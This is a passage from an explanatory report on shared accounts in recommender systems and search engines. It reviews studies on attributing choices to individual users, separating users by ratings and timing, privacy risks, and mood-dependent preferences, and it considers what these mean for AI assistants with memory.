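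Attribution helped most on machines with varied histories or many searchers, and when a person accounted for roughly 40% to 60% of the machine's clicks. Such even sharing was unusual. On machines with two searchers, the busier one made 83% of the queries on average, and someone who accounts for over 80% of a profile loses little by sharing it. The gain was over 20% for queries on which people in general click many different results. Among topics, it was largest for news and social issues and smallest for adult content and for children's and teenagers' topics, probably because, as White and Awadallah suggest, only some members of a household look at these.

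To see how often attribution changed the outcome, the researchers took a separate sample of 132,887 queries from 1,000 machines, again using related queries. The searcher's own profile did better than the whole machine's on 20.88% of queries and worse on 8.78%, and the two did equally well on the remaining 70.34%. Training a classifier to choose between the profiles for each query raised the gain in F1 from 19.0% to 23.0%, so even with perfect knowledge of who was searching, using everyone's data was sometimes better.

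The searcher's own profile did better on balance in 27 of every 100 queries in the first sample, but only 12 in the second. The samples covered different machines, and the lower figure seems safer to rely on. Both samples also exclude queries for which the searcher had no usable history. This probably makes attribution look more useful than it would be in practice, because newcomers and occasional users have the least data of their own.

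### Varied tastes and the choice of method

*The Impact of Profile Coherence on Recommendation Performance for Shared Accounts* (Lian, Li and colleagues, 2017) looked at smart televisions, which can rarely identify who is watching. It defined profile coherence as the average similarity between the items in an account's history. In the bookshop example, the parent's three novels have a coherence of 0.5, and so do the child's three books. The family account has 15 pairs of books, six with a similarity of 0.5 and nine with a similarity of 0, so its coherence is 0.2.

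Using a large log of what people watched, the researchers found that a profile's coherence affected the accuracy and diversity of its recommendations and the popularity of the recommended programmes. They tested only versions of item-based filtering, though they expected other methods to be affected too. Coherence is easy to calculate because it requires no information about who was watching. But it measures how varied a profile is, which doesn't depend only on whether the account is shared. Someone who lives alone and likes both opera and wrestling has a less coherent profile than a couple who watch only football.

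Edwards (2009), in *Quantifying the multi-user account problem for collaborative filtering based recommender systems*, compared the user-based and item-based methods on accounts with several users. Sharing made the user-based method's predictions significantly worse but had little effect on the item-based method's. A likely reason is that the user-based method compares whole histories. A history that is half crime novels and half dinosaur books doesn't closely resemble that of a typical crime reader or a typical child, so the system finds poor matches for both people.

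Edwards' result is compatible with the many problems Verstrepen and Goethals found in item-based lists, because predicting whether someone will like a particular dinosaur book is a different task from choosing ten books out of thousands. An item-based system can base the prediction on the most similar books in the account, which are mostly the child's. When it makes a list, it has to rank the dinosaur book against every crime novel and the cookbook. The system can therefore predict the child's tastes quite well and still never recommend anything for the child.

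How effective a remedy looks also depends on the recommendation method it is compared with. *User identification within a shared account*, a study of internet television, reported that separating an account's viewers improved results three- to eightfold. But the comparison was with user-based filtering, the method that Edwards found most vulnerable to account sharing.

### Damage to people who don't share

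Collaborative filtering learns from everyone's accounts, so a family's shared account can affect what strangers are recommended. *Revealing, Analyzing, and Mitigating the Adverse Impact of Shared Accounts* (Jing, Lian and Wang, 2025) gives the example of a father who watches science fiction and a son who watches cartoons. If many families are like theirs, the system learns that science fiction and cartoons go together, and a man who lives alone and likes *Interstellar* starts getting cartoons.

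To measure the effect, researchers trained the same recommender twice on each of three datasets, two of purchases and one of short videos. The first time, every account had one user. The second time, they left half the accounts alone and turned the rest into shared accounts by swapping items between pairs of users. Swapping kept the number of accounts and the amount of data the same, so neither could explain a difference in the results. They then tested only the accounts they had left alone.

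| Dataset | No shared accounts | Half shared | Change | Half shared, with product text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.0403 | 0.0240 | −40% | 0.0515 |
| Beauty products | 0.1164 | 0.0927 | −20% | 0.1108 |
| Short videos | 0.0632 | 0.0560 | −11% | 0.0616 |

The numbers are recall for a list of 20 recommendations, which is the share of a user's held-back items that appeared in the list. Recall is low even without sharing because the recommender has to pick a few items from more than 12,000. For clothing, it found about 4% of the held-back items without sharing and 2.4% with it.

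Jing and colleagues traced the damage to the recommender's internal map of items, where similar items should be close together. Of the relevant items that dropped down a user's list, 79% to 90% had moved away from the things that user had bought or watched. The share depended on the dataset and on how many neighbours the researchers counted. Most of the irrelevant items that rose up the list had moved closer to them.

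Adding links between items with similar descriptions repaired much of this damage, since a description of a cartoon doesn't depend on who watched it. Recall regained about three quarters of what it had lost for beauty products and short videos, and rose above its original level for clothing. But the original recommender had no descriptions, so some of the improvement may come from the extra information rather than from undoing the effects of sharing.

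The losses are probably larger than in most real services. Half the accounts were shared, and Jing and colleagues deliberately arranged the swaps so that 50 pairs of dissimilar, fairly popular items often appeared together. Real households have recurring patterns, such as grandparents with grandchildren, so the mechanism is plausible even if the percentages are too high. Each shared account in the experiment mixed only two people.

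### Why the results differ

Sharing an account does little harm when people like the same things. If both partners read crime novels, a joint account gives the system twice as many crime novels to learn from without misleading it. White and Awadallah's results are consistent with this. When they described interests only by broad headings such as Sports, the gain in F1 from attributing searches to individual people fell from 19.0% to 10.3% on related queries. People who share a computer seem more likely to have a general interest in sport in common than an interest in the same sport.

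Splitting an account also leaves less data for each person. In White and Awadallah's study, machines averaged 333 clicks over the six months. If one of two people made 17% of them, that person's profile would be based on about 57 clicks, spread over many topics. The profile would describe the right person but miss interests they had not yet searched for. This is probably why recall fell in the first comparison, since the whole machine's history contains everything in the individual's history and more.

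How much a remedy helps therefore depends on whether the harm from mixing in other people's data outweighs the benefit of having more data. The benefit is often at least as large for a couple with similar tastes. The harm is larger for the parent and child in the bookshop example, although the child may have bought too little for a separate profile to be much use at first. An experiment that merges random strangers will tend to exaggerate the harm to a family.

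Strangers do share AI accounts, however. Song and colleagues describe subscriptions run by outside companies, which typically put three to six people on one account and give them no direct way to contact each other. These people may have nothing in common besides the shared bill, so the experiments with random users could be a better guide to them than studies of households.

### From films to advice

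The percentages in these studies do not transfer to AI assistants. They measure whether software predicted a click, a purchase or a view, and there is no such simple test of whether an assistant helped someone write a difficult letter. Mistakes also have different consequences, because people can scroll past a bad film suggestion but may not recognize bad advice.

Generality, dominance and presentation don't all carry over equally to assistants. The recommender chose the cookbook because it added up small similarities across the whole account. An assistant that stores separate notes doesn't add them up this way, so it is less likely to give bland answers that suit everybody slightly. Dominance seems more likely to carry over, at least where the assistant condenses its notes into a short summary. If one person has 83% of the conversations, most of the summary will probably be about that person.

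Presentation could be a worse problem for an assistant, which usually gives one answer, than for a recommender, which can list five suggestions for each person and let them choose. If the assistant recommends a cheap hotel because somebody else on the account is short of money, the user sees the recommendation but not the reason. Verstrepen and Goethals' idea of showing the evidence beside each suggestion would help, since the user could spot a note about someone else.

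Shared accounts can affect strangers' recommendations only when one model learns from everyone's accounts. A chatbot's memory store belongs to one account, so other people's shared accounts can't corrupt it. A similar effect might occur when a company trains a common model on its users' chats, but an experiment on shopping data can't show how large it would be.

White and Awadallah's work on related queries is the most relevant to assistants, because assistants also retrieve past conversations by topic. In their data, matching by topic greatly improved predictions and made it more important to know who was searching. They matched on single words, and an assistant's search is more sophisticated, so the size of the effect may differ.

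They also found that 97% of search sessions came from a single person, and they attributed the rest to errors in detecting where sessions began and ended. If chatbot conversations are similar, an assistant could assign a whole conversation to one person instead of judging each message separately. That would give it far more text to identify who is typing, though it would not help much with a kitchen speaker that several people talk to at the same time.

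## Can a system tell from behaviour alone who made each choice?

White and Awadallah could measure the benefit of attribution only because their volunteers recorded who was searching. Few services have such a record, so researchers have tried to work out from ratings, search terms and the times of activity how many people use an account and who did what. Film ratings alone are a weak clue in real households. The time of a choice is often a much better clue, though it works best when the system already has some examples labelled with the person who made the choice.

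### Splitting an account by its ratings

*Guess Who Rated This Movie* takes on a hard version of the problem, in which the software sees nothing except films and their ratings. It starts from a model that many recommenders use. Each film has a list of numbers, v, describing its qualities. These might correspond to how violent or how childish the film is, but the software learns them from everybody's ratings and nobody labels them. Each person has a matching list, u, for how much they like each quality, and a number, z, for how generously they rate in general. The person's rating of a film is then

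u · v + z + error

where u · v means multiplying each number in one list by its partner in the other and adding up the results. The error is random noise.

If films had only one quality, a person's ratings would lie close to a straight line on a graph of rating against that quality, and two people's ratings would lie close to two lines. With 10 or 30 qualities, as in the paper, each line becomes a flat surface in many dimensions. The ratings from a shared account are points scattered around several surfaces, one for each person, and sorting the points by surface is called subspace clustering.

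The software has to find each person's tastes and also decide who rated what. It looks for the combination with the smallest average squared error,

(1/m) Σ [r(j) − u(p(j)) · v(j) − z(p(j))]²

where m is the number of rated films, r(j) is the rating of film j, and p(j) is the person to whom the software assigns that film. Finding everything at once is difficult, but each half is easy given the other. The algorithm therefore begins with a random assignment and alternates between two steps. It fits u and z for each person to the films currently assigned to them, using ordinary linear regression. Then it reassigns every film to the person whose profile predicts its rating most closely. It stops when the assignments no longer change.

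Suppose a parent and a child have rated six films between them, and each film is described by a single number, from −1 for films aimed at adults to 1 for films aimed at children.

| Film | Quality | Rating | Who rated it | Group at the start | Group after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime thriller | −1 | 5 | Parent | 1 | 1 |
| Adventure film | 0.5 | 2 | Parent | 1 | 1 |
| Talking-dog cartoon | 1 | 1 | Parent | 2 | 1 |
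| War film | −1 | 1 | Child | 1 | 2 |
| Courtroom drama | −0.5 | 2 | Child | 2 | 2 |
| Dinosaur cartoon | 1 | 5 | Child | 2 | 2 |

The random start puts two films in the wrong group. Regression on the first group predicts a rating of 2.33 − 0.67v, and on the second, 2.33 + 0.67v. For the talking-dog cartoon, the first formula gives 1.67 and the second gives 3. The actual rating was 1, which is closer to 1.67, so the cartoon moves to group 1. The war film moves to group 2 for the same reason, and the other four stay where they are. Fitting again gives 3 − 2v for the parent and 3 + 2v for the child, which match all six ratings exactly.

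From a different starting grouping, the algorithm can reach the wrong split. If group 1 begins with the crime thriller, the adventure film and the dinosaur cartoon, the algorithm ends up assigning both ratings of 5 to one person and all the low ratings to another. It stops there because no single reassignment improves the fit. In this example, trying several starts and keeping the result with the smallest error solves the problem.

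Even if the algorithm separates the two people's ratings perfectly, it returns only group 1 and group 2, and nothing in the ratings shows which group is the parent's. A rating for a film with a quality of 0 would also be impossible to assign, because both people would give the film a 3.

### How well the ratings work

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on data from the CAMRa 2011 film recommendation challenge. The data included 290 real households whose members had rated films under separate identities. For the 272 households with two members, the researchers simulated a shared account by merging the two sets of ratings, then checked whether the software could separate them again. They also made 300 artificial households by pairing random Netflix users who had each rated at least 500 films.

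The first task was to tell shared accounts from single ones. Two profiles always fit an account at least as well as one, so the test asks whether the improvement is large enough. It calls an account shared if

MSE₁ − MSE₂ > τ × log(m) / m

where MSE₁ and MSE₂ are the average squared errors with one and two profiles. A higher τ makes the test more cautious.

Researchers often summarize such a test by its AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a randomly chosen shared account scores higher than a randomly chosen single-user one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The AUC was 0.77 for the real households and 0.98 for the artificial Netflix ones. At one cutoff, the software identified roughly 70% of the shared accounts, but 40% of the accounts it flagged had only one user.

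The second task was to assign each film to the right person. The score was the share of films assigned correctly, after the researchers matched the algorithm's two groups to the two people in whichever way gave the better result, so it couldn't fall below 50%. To find out how high it could go by chance, they randomly split the films of single users between two imaginary people and ran the algorithm on those. Real households had to score above 59% to beat chance at the 5% significance level, and 41% of them did. For the artificial households, the threshold was 52%, and 88% passed.

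The results for the real households were modest. The software could pass the test while getting four films in ten wrong, and it still failed for most households. But it could often assign a few films with confidence, those that one profile predicted well and the other very badly, even in households where it could not sort the rest.

### Why real households are harder

People who live together often like the same films. Zhang and colleagues found that identifying who rated each film worked best when two separate profiles fitted the ratings much better than one shared profile, and failed when the two people had similar profiles. In those households, though, knowing who rated a film hardly improved the predictions, so these failures matter less for recommending films.

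That reassurance doesn't apply well to an AI assistant. A couple might agree about every film but have different allergies, jobs and secrets. Confusing them would be harmless when the assistant suggests a film, but could do serious harm when it helps one of them write to a doctor.

The gap between 0.77 and 0.98 also exists partly because the researchers took their Netflix users from accounts that their own method had already classified as belonging to one person. When they tested whether the method could tell these accounts from merged pairs, the single ones were bound to look single. The Netflix users had also rated a great many films, which reduces the effect of luck and probably explains why the threshold for beating chance was lower.

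Results from two ordinary clustering methods, which mainly group similar films, suggest that variety in an account's films is weak evidence that several people use it. On the real households, one of these methods assigned films slightly more accurately than the alternating algorithm, but the two methods' AUCs for detecting shared accounts were only 0.61 and 0.45. Presumably, software told to find two groups can split most people's films into two, whether or not anyone else uses the account.

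### How many Netflix accounts were shared?

Zhang and colleagues then applied their method to all 54,390 Netflix accounts with more than 500 ratings, using two decision rules. The first, the Bayesian information criterion, is a standard statistical formula that penalizes each additional profile. It classed 17,558 accounts (32%) as shared. The second rule flagged 4,072 accounts (7%) where adding a profile helped far more than usual. The first rule had also flagged all of these.

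Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, because Netflix's data did not record who was watching. The researchers looked at some of the accounts that both rules had flagged. In one account, four of the eight films that the software assigned most confidently to the first person were children's and family films, and four of the second person's eight were dramas. This looks like a child and an adult sharing an account, but it could also be one parent who watches cartoons at the weekend.

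They also tested whether separating people improved recommendations in the 272 households. One method listed the six films with the highest predicted ratings for the whole account, and another listed the top three for each inferred person. The separate lists overlapped 14% more with the films the two people had rated highest. However, the separate profiles were about 14% worse at predicting individual ratings, even though the researchers specified who had rated each film in the test.

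Both results make sense if the two people agree about most films and disagree strongly about a few. A single profile predicts the many ordinary ratings well because it learns from everyone's data. Separate profiles do better on the favourites. A blend of the shared and separate profiles beat either alone on both measures, which suggests that a system shouldn't rely completely on an uncertain split between users.

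### The day of the week

The CAMRa challenge itself set an easier task. Contestants were given each household member's labelled history and had to identify who had made 5,450 further ratings. Bento, Fawaz and colleagues (2011) found in *Identifying Users From Their Rating Patterns* that the ratings themselves helped surprisingly little.

| Information used | Ratings assigned to the wrong person |
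|---|---|
| Which household member rates more films | 39% |
| Predicted tastes | 37% |
| Day of the week | 11% |
| Day and hour | 5% |
| Day, hour, month and film | 4% |

Predicting each person's rating and picking the person whose prediction was closer to the actual rating was barely better than always naming the more active member. Knowing only the day of the week cut the errors to less than a third. In one household, one person rated films mostly at weekends and the other in the middle of the week. Bento and colleagues scored the difference between members' weekly habits from 0 (identical) to 1 (never rating on the same weekday), and more than 70% of households scored above 0.8.

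That is a very high degree of separation for people who live together, and the way the data arose may exaggerate it. The timestamps record when someone rated a film, not necessarily when they watched it, so a person who rates thirty films in one sitting on a Sunday has thirty Sunday ratings. The researchers produced most of these figures by hiding a small share of ratings at random, so some ratings from that sitting would be in the test and the rest in the labelled history. A system could then match the hidden ratings to the sitting they came from, which is easier than recognizing the same person in a new week.

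The method also depends on labels showing who made each choice. Without them, a service can detect that an account is busy on Sundays and Wednesdays, but not whether two people have different routines or one person has two free evenings.

### Separating people in search logs

In 2014, White, Hassan and colleagues ran the largest test, using the same kind of data as the search experiments in the previous section. *From Devices to People* analyzed 576 million queries that 3.8 million Americans had made on 1.7 million machines over two years. More than one person had used 56.5% of the machines. Two people had searched on 27% of them, three on 14% and four on 7%.

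Shared machines were busier. They had about 20% more queries a day than machines with one searcher and 44% more clicks. Their activity was also more spread out, which the researchers measured with normalized entropy,

H = −Σ p log(p) / log(n)

where n is the number of categories, such as the seven days of the week, and p is the share of queries in each. H is 0 if every query falls on one day and 1 if the queries are spread evenly. It rose with the number of searchers for days and for times of day. It also rose for topics, though less, and for reading level, as one would expect when adults and children use the same machine. Interests that seldom go together in one person turned up together more often too. When the researchers estimated how closely pairs of topics were related, 90% of pairs looked more closely related on shared machines than on single-user ones.

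The researchers trained a classifier on about 70 such measures and tested it on machines that were not in the training data. It correctly identified whether a machine was shared in 86% of cases, compared with 56.5% for labelling every machine as shared, and had an AUC of 0.94. Time of day was again the most efficient clue. A classifier that used only how searches were spread over six four-hour blocks had an AUC of 0.90. References to a husband or a roommate were quite reliable when they appeared, but a classifier that relied on them missed more than half of the shared machines.

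Counting the searchers was harder. The estimates were off by 0.64 people on average, compared with 1.48 for guesses drawn at random from the overall distribution. Topics helped more than timing here, perhaps because several people's routines overlap. The most useful single measure was the share of queries about children's and teenagers' subjects.

Finally, White and colleagues tried to assign new queries to people, using only shared machines that the classifier had recognized as shared. They first trained a model to judge whether two search sessions came from the same person, based on features such as how many weeks apart the sessions were, their length and the words they had in common. They used this model to sort the first 90% of each machine's sessions into groups, one for each estimated searcher. They then used the first query of each later session to find the most similar earlier session.

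| Searchers on the machine | Most similar session was by the right person | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77% | 51% |
| 3 | 65% | 34% |
| 4 | 53% | 26% |
| 5 | 45% | 21% |
| 6 to 10 | 36% | 18% |
| All | 74% | 48% |

The baseline treats the machine's whole history as one person's, and its score reflects how much of that history belongs to the current searcher. It is a weak comparison, because the busiest searcher accounted for about 64% of past sessions, and always naming that person would probably be right about 64% of the time. The gain over that simple guess may therefore be around ten percentage points. In White and Awadallah's later sample, the busier of two searchers accounted for an even larger share, which would make the guess harder to beat. However, always naming the busiest person gets every query by anyone else wrong.

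The 74% also makes the system look better than it would in practice, because the researchers could look up who had made the most similar session, while a working search engine would have only the group that session belonged to. On average, 66% of the sessions in the chosen group came from the person who was searching.

These results are the most relevant older evidence for AI assistants, because people also type to a search engine and often return to the same subjects. A conversation has many more words than a query, which should make reading level and references to family members more useful for telling users apart. But the classifier was trained on data from more than a million machines with labelled users. A company would need similar labels for chats, and the accuracy of a model trained on searches from 2011 to 2013 is weak evidence of how accurate a chat model would be.

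### Television and hidden viewers

Television services can't usually rely on typed words to tell viewers apart, so they have used viewing times. *User identification within a shared account* assumes that the members of a household watch different programmes at different times, such as after dinner or at the weekend. According to later papers, its method divides the day into periods, assigns the viewing in each period to one "virtual user", and merges virtual users whose viewing is similar. If a child watches cartoons before school and again at five o'clock, the method merges the virtual users for those two periods into one.

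The assumption fails when people watch together, and when a parent and a child watch different things in the same period on different days. Comparisons with newer methods suggest that the approach performs poorly, but their results differ. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2019) reported in *Parallel Split-Join Networks for Shared Account Cross-domain Sequential Recommendations* that its list of 20 programmes included the next entertainment programme for 35% of sequences. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reported 9% for the same method in *Time Interval-enhanced Graph Neural Network for Shared-account Cross-domain Sequential Recommendation*, using logs from the same smart-television company. The two teams prepared the logs differently, so small differences between such methods probably mean little.

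Yang, Sarkhel and colleagues used device and location as well as time in *Personalized Video Recommendations for Shared Accounts*. Their software looks for circumstances in which an account's preferences differ, such as watching on a phone or on the living-room television, and uses the circumstances of a new session to predict which preferences apply. In simulated accounts, where the preferred genre depended entirely on the device, this greatly reduced the error in predicted ratings. On a month of real logs from 12,022 accounts, it helped only slightly. A simpler method that divided each account into separate users did worse than leaving the accounts undivided, which the researchers attributed to having too little data per user.

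They call what their software finds a "persona", and acknowledge that two personas may be the same person in different situations. Someone who watches news on the train and comedies in bed would have two. This hardly matters for choosing the next video, but it matters a great deal if a system treats one persona's private information as somebody else's.

Most of the neural networks that followed had no separate step for identifying viewers. Sun and colleagues trained a network to predict what a household would watch next from its history on an entertainment service and an educational one. The network gives every account the same number of hidden "roles", which might correspond to parents and children. For each programme in the history, a gate with values between 0 and 1 controls how much the network's summary of each role changes. The network then combines the summaries to make its prediction.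 It is trained only on whether it predicts the right programme, so a role doesn't have to match a person.

The researchers tried between one and five roles and found that the number made little difference. They say three or four worked best, which they take as a sign that the roles reflect the size of modern families. But in the newer of their two networks, a single role gave the highest recall for lists of 20 on both services. Guo and colleagues also assumed a fixed number of hidden users, and found on the television logs that two worked best and one worst, with results declining as they added more than two. The same households can't typically have three or four members in one paper and two in the other. The best setting probably reflects how each network stores varied tastes more than how many people were watching.

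### Estimating the number of people

Recent work tries to avoid assuming a fixed number of users per account. *DisenReason*, published in March 2026, notes that methods as recent as LightGC²N, from 2025, still make that assumption. Its own network separates an account's history into faster and slower patterns, much as audio software separates high and low notes, then combines them into a summary of the whole account. It extracts one hidden user from the summary, subtracts that user, and repeats this on what remains until a new user looks too similar to the previous one.

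Its recommendations were better than those of every earlier method it was tested against, by up to 12.6% on a measure that rewards putting the right item near the top of a short list. There is much less evidence that it counts people correctly. The paper shows that the estimated number of users varies across a selection of television accounts, but nobody recorded how many people actually used those televisions. The experiments also included Amazon accounts that researchers had made by merging two, three or four customers. A direct check should have been possible there, but the paper doesn't report one. A similarity threshold also affects when the network stops looking for more people, and the researchers chose the value that gave the best recommendations.

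Counting the people on an account may be the wrong goal, because the number changes. Song and colleagues interviewed people about streaming and found one account with at least nine users. They also found that people who shared an account to split the cost often left and were replaced. One owner looked online for a stranger to replace someone who had left. A system that had correctly counted four users would still need to detect when one of them was replaced, and stop applying the old member's tastes to the new one. None of the methods above was tested on this.

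A mistake is also hard to detect. To test a method, researchers can merge known users or pay a panel to sign in, but an ordinary service can only measure whether its recommendations get more clicks. Clicks can increase even when the software splits one person with two hobbies into two "users", so an increase doesn't confirm that the split is right. If an assistant that stores facts about people makes this mistake, it might forget on Tuesday what the same person explained on Monday.

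### What separation reveals about a home

Zhang and colleagues point out that sharing an account can protect a household's privacy, even if people don't intend it to, because the combined ratings hide who lives there. A system that separates the members could reveal the household's make-up to a company that wants to target advertising. They are especially concerned about public datasets because their method needs only ratings. They suggest that people might one day hide details such as their gender by adding or changing ratings to look like several users.

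The clues that help tell users apart can also reveal private details about them. In the search study, the best measure for counting the people who shared a machine was how often it was used to search for children's and teenagers' subjects, so the system estimated the size of a household partly by detecting a child. Timing is revealing too, because a record of who uses a machine at which hours is also a rough record of when each person is at home. A new evening routine could reveal that someone has moved in or that a couple has separated.

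White and colleagues also see a privacy benefit. If software can separate people's histories, one person's sensitive searches are less likely to affect what another person sees on the same machine. Separation can therefore protect members of a household from each other, while giving the company more information about all of them. The company could limit what it learns by keeping the groupings on the device or discarding them after each session. But it would still be making the inference without asking, often about a child or a guest who never agreed to the service's terms.

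## How far do one person's preferences shift with mood and circumstances?

When a system splits an account into two "users", both may be the same person in different moods. In several studies of everyday behaviour, one person's behaviour varied more from one occasion to the next than average behaviour varied between people, although some of that variation was measurement error. It is often impossible to tell from choices alone whether two patterns come from one person or two.

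A mood-dependent preference is one that a person has only in some emotional states or circumstances. Someone may want blunt criticism of a job application on most days but encouragement after a rejection. The wish for encouragement fades and then comes back with the next rejection, whereas a lasting change of taste doesn't reverse like this. An economics lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare also distinguishes temporary fluctuations due to hunger or mood from long-term changes due to things like ageing or addiction.

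Preferences can also vary with a person's role, regardless of mood. A lawyer may want formal prose at work and jokes at home. Some variation is just noise, as when somebody taps the wrong button or picks at random between two answers they like equally.

*Personas Are Not People* (2026) borrows a formula from personality research that helps keep these apart:

Y = τ + s(X) + ε

In the model Y = τ + s(X) + ε, Y is what a person does, τ (tau) is their stable level, s(X) is their response to the situation X, and ε (epsilon) is noise. Suppose Y is how blunt a reply someone wants, from 0 to 10. Their stable level is 6, and exhaustion lowers it by 3, so on a bad evening they want about a 3. Being at work might add 2, whatever their mood. If they have permanently come to want less bluntness, τ has fallen, and a night's sleep won't restore it. A single request for a gentle reply could reflect exhaustion,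 a lasting change or noise. Telling these apart takes several observations in the same situation and several in different ones.

### How much choices vary within one person

Music gives some of the best evidence, because people choose it often and in every kind of mood. *Modeling Music-Selection Behavior in Everyday Life* (Greb, Steffens and Schlotz, 2019) used experience sampling to follow 119 people for ten days. A phone app prompted them 14 times a day to report whether they were listening to music, what they were doing and how they felt. They also rated the music on eight scales, such as calming to exciting. The analysis covered 2,674 occasions when they had chosen the music themselves.

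On average, 16% of the variance in these ratings came from differences between people, and 84% came from differences between occasions for the same person. People in a better mood than usual chose happier music, and people who felt more energetic than usual chose more exciting music. Their reason for listening also mattered a great deal, but their personality traits did not help predict the music.

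Mood does not explain the whole 84%, which also includes the effects of activity, company and careless ratings. The scales describe how the music sounded, not its genre or artist, so a person who plays only jazz, slow at bedtime and fast at the gym, would vary a lot on them and still have a very stable taste. The participants were also young, with an average age of 24, and listened for at least two hours on most days. *Music listening patterns and their associations with mood regulation*, a similar 14-day study, found that differences between people accounted for 30% of the variance in tempo, compared with 10% in the study by Greb and colleagues. The share of variance between people depends on who takes part and what they rate.

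Streaming logs are far larger but harder to interpret. Heggli, Stupacher and Vuust (2021), in *Diurnal fluctuations in musical preference*, analyzed over two billion plays on Spotify and found that the music fell into five time blocks, from morning to late night, which followed the same order every day of the week. The average differences between blocks were tiny. Mean tempo stayed between 122.3 and 122.8 beats a minute, a difference too small to hear.

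Spotify's data did not identify individual listeners, so the late-night block could come from people whose taste changes after midnight or from different people who are awake then. Heggli and colleagues think different listeners are unlikely to be the main explanation, partly because an earlier study found similar daily rhythms across age groups and sexes. They also had software guess the best time of day for 253 playlists. The playlists' owners agreed with 63% of the guesses, but they saw each guess before answering, which may have influenced them. For video, the closest evidence is Yang and colleagues' test on real viewing logs, where adding the time, place and device improved predictions only slightly.

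*Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) is the study whose data comes closest to how people write to a chatbot. It took three Reddit posts by each of 1,667 users, each from a different forum, and had GPT-4o fill in psychological questionnaires as if it were the person who wrote the post. Between 72% and 74% of the variance in the 26 resulting scores came from differences between posts by the same person. People do sound different when they post about debt in one forum and a break-up in another.

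That percentage probably overstates how much people change because, as *Personas Are Not People* points out, it includes measurement noise. Harry and colleagues argue that noise can't be the main cause, because the share was nearly the same for all 26 scores and for two ways of extracting them. But the shares would also be similar if all the scores were equally noisy. The two methods' scores for the same trait had an average correlation of only 0.06, so at least one method must measure individual traits poorly.

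### Predicting what one will want in another mood

If an assistant asks people what they want in general, their answers lean towards how they feel at that moment. Economists call this projection bias, the tendency of people to overestimate how much their future tastes will resemble their present ones. Psychologists describe a hot–cold empathy gap. People in a "hot" state, such as hunger, anger or fear, find it hard to imagine what they will want when they are calm, and calm people find it hard to imagine what they will want in a hot state.

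In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 employees in Amsterdam. Each employee chose between fruit and unhealthy snacks, such as chocolate bars and crisps, for delivery a week later. The researchers told each of them whether the snack would arrive right after lunch, when most people are full, or in the late afternoon, when most are hungry. When it arrived, the employees could change their minds.

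| State when ordering | State a week later | Ordered an unhealthy snack | Took one on the day (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | Hungry | 78% | 92% |
| Full | Hungry | 56% | 88% |
| Hungry | Full | 44% | 82% |
| Full | Full | 26% | 70% |

People allowed for how hungry they would be. Orders for a hungry moment were 30 to 34 percentage points less healthy than orders for a full one. Being hungry when ordering made orders another 18 to 22 points less healthy, even though it had no bearing on how hungry people would be the following week. The last column shows that even people who were full both times mostly switched to junk food when it was in front of them. Read and van Leeuwen attribute this to self-control rather than a failure of prediction. This raises the question of which choice an assistant should respect, which the next section discusses.

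Busse, Pope and colleagues (2012), in *Projection Bias in the Car and Housing Markets*, set out the standard formula for the bias:

predicted value = (1 − α) × value in the future state + α × value in the present state

When people predict how much they will value something later, α (alpha) is the weight they give to its value to them now. If α is 0, the prediction is accurate. Suppose a chocolate bar is worth 8 to someone who is hungry and 2 to the same person when full, while an apple is always worth 4. With α at 0.4, the hungry person predicts that after lunch the chocolate will be worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4. That is more than the apple's 4, so they order the chocolate for after lunch. When it arrives, they are full and would rather have the apple.

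The bias also affects expensive decisions, though less. In records of more than 40 million American car sales, Busse and colleagues found that when the weather was 20°F warmer than normal for the season, convertibles' share of sales rose by 8.5%, or about two extra convertibles in every thousand cars. Buyers were also more likely to trade a car in quickly if they had bought it in unusual weather. In Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang's *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (2007), customers who ordered winter clothing on a day 30°F colder were about 4% more likely to return it.

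People misjudge one another in the same way. In *An Experiment on Interpersonal Projection Bias*, Bushong and Gagnon-Bartsch (2021) paid 1,566 people online to do the dull job of counting symbols in a grid, then asked how much more they would do for extra money. Those who had done only five rounds overestimated their own willingness to work after twenty rounds by about 30%, and that of other people who had done twenty by about 50%. Roughly half of the error about others came from not knowing how tedious the task would become, so projection accounts for only part of it. Similarly, a parent who is full of energy on Saturday morning may tell a shared assistant that the whole family likes long walks.

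A person's state can also distort what software infers about their character. *Times Are Changing* (2022) reports an experiment that varied the state in which people decided how to spread work over time. Economists use such decisions to estimate patience, which they usually treat as a stable trait. The estimate differed by up to 44% depending on the state, although the delays were the same.

### Two people or two moods?

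Suppose Dana and Lee share a music account. Dana makes 60% of the choices and picks calm music 90% of the time. Lee makes the other 40% and picks calm music 20% of the time. Statisticians call the combined record a mixture:

P(a) = w₁ × P₁(a) + w₂ × P₂(a)

P(a) is the chance that the account's next choice is option a. P₁ and P₂ are the chances of a under each source of choices, and the weights w₁ and w₂, which add up to 1, are each source's share of the choices. For calm music, P(a) is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62.

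Priya lives alone. She is tired 60% of the time, and she picks calm music 90% of the time when she is tired and 20% of the time when she isn't. The formula for her account is the same as for Dana and Lee's, except that each weight is a mood's share of the choices instead of a person's. If her tiredness comes and goes on the same schedule as Dana and Lee take turns, every possible sequence of songs is as likely on her account as on theirs.

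More data won't settle the matter. By Bayes' rule, evidence changes the odds of two explanations according to how much more probable it is under one than under the other:

odds after = odds before × P(data | two people) / P(data | one person with two moods)

Here the two probabilities are equal, so the ratio is 1. If one account in ten is shared, the chance that this one is shared is still one in ten after a million songs. A clustering method can find the two patterns of choice, but the number of people it reports is an assumption.

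Economists have long known about this double meaning. *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility* (2018) notes that the standard model of random choice can describe either one person whose preferences vary or a population of people with fixed preferences. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) lists the same two sources of randomness in choice data.

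Choice data can sometimes rule out both a group of people with fixed preferences and one person whose preferences change with mood. In *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025) give an example with three products, any of which a shop can label as recommended. Shoppers choose product A 70% of the time when nothing is labelled, 45% when only B or only C is, and 10% when both are. The test assumes that each shopper has a fixed ranking and that a label only makes the labelled product more attractive. B's label then draws 25% of shoppers away from A, and so does C's. Together they can draw away at most 50%, so at least 20% should still choose A, not 10%. The same arithmetic applies if one shopper's ranking changes with mood, so data that pass the test still don't reveal how many people there are.

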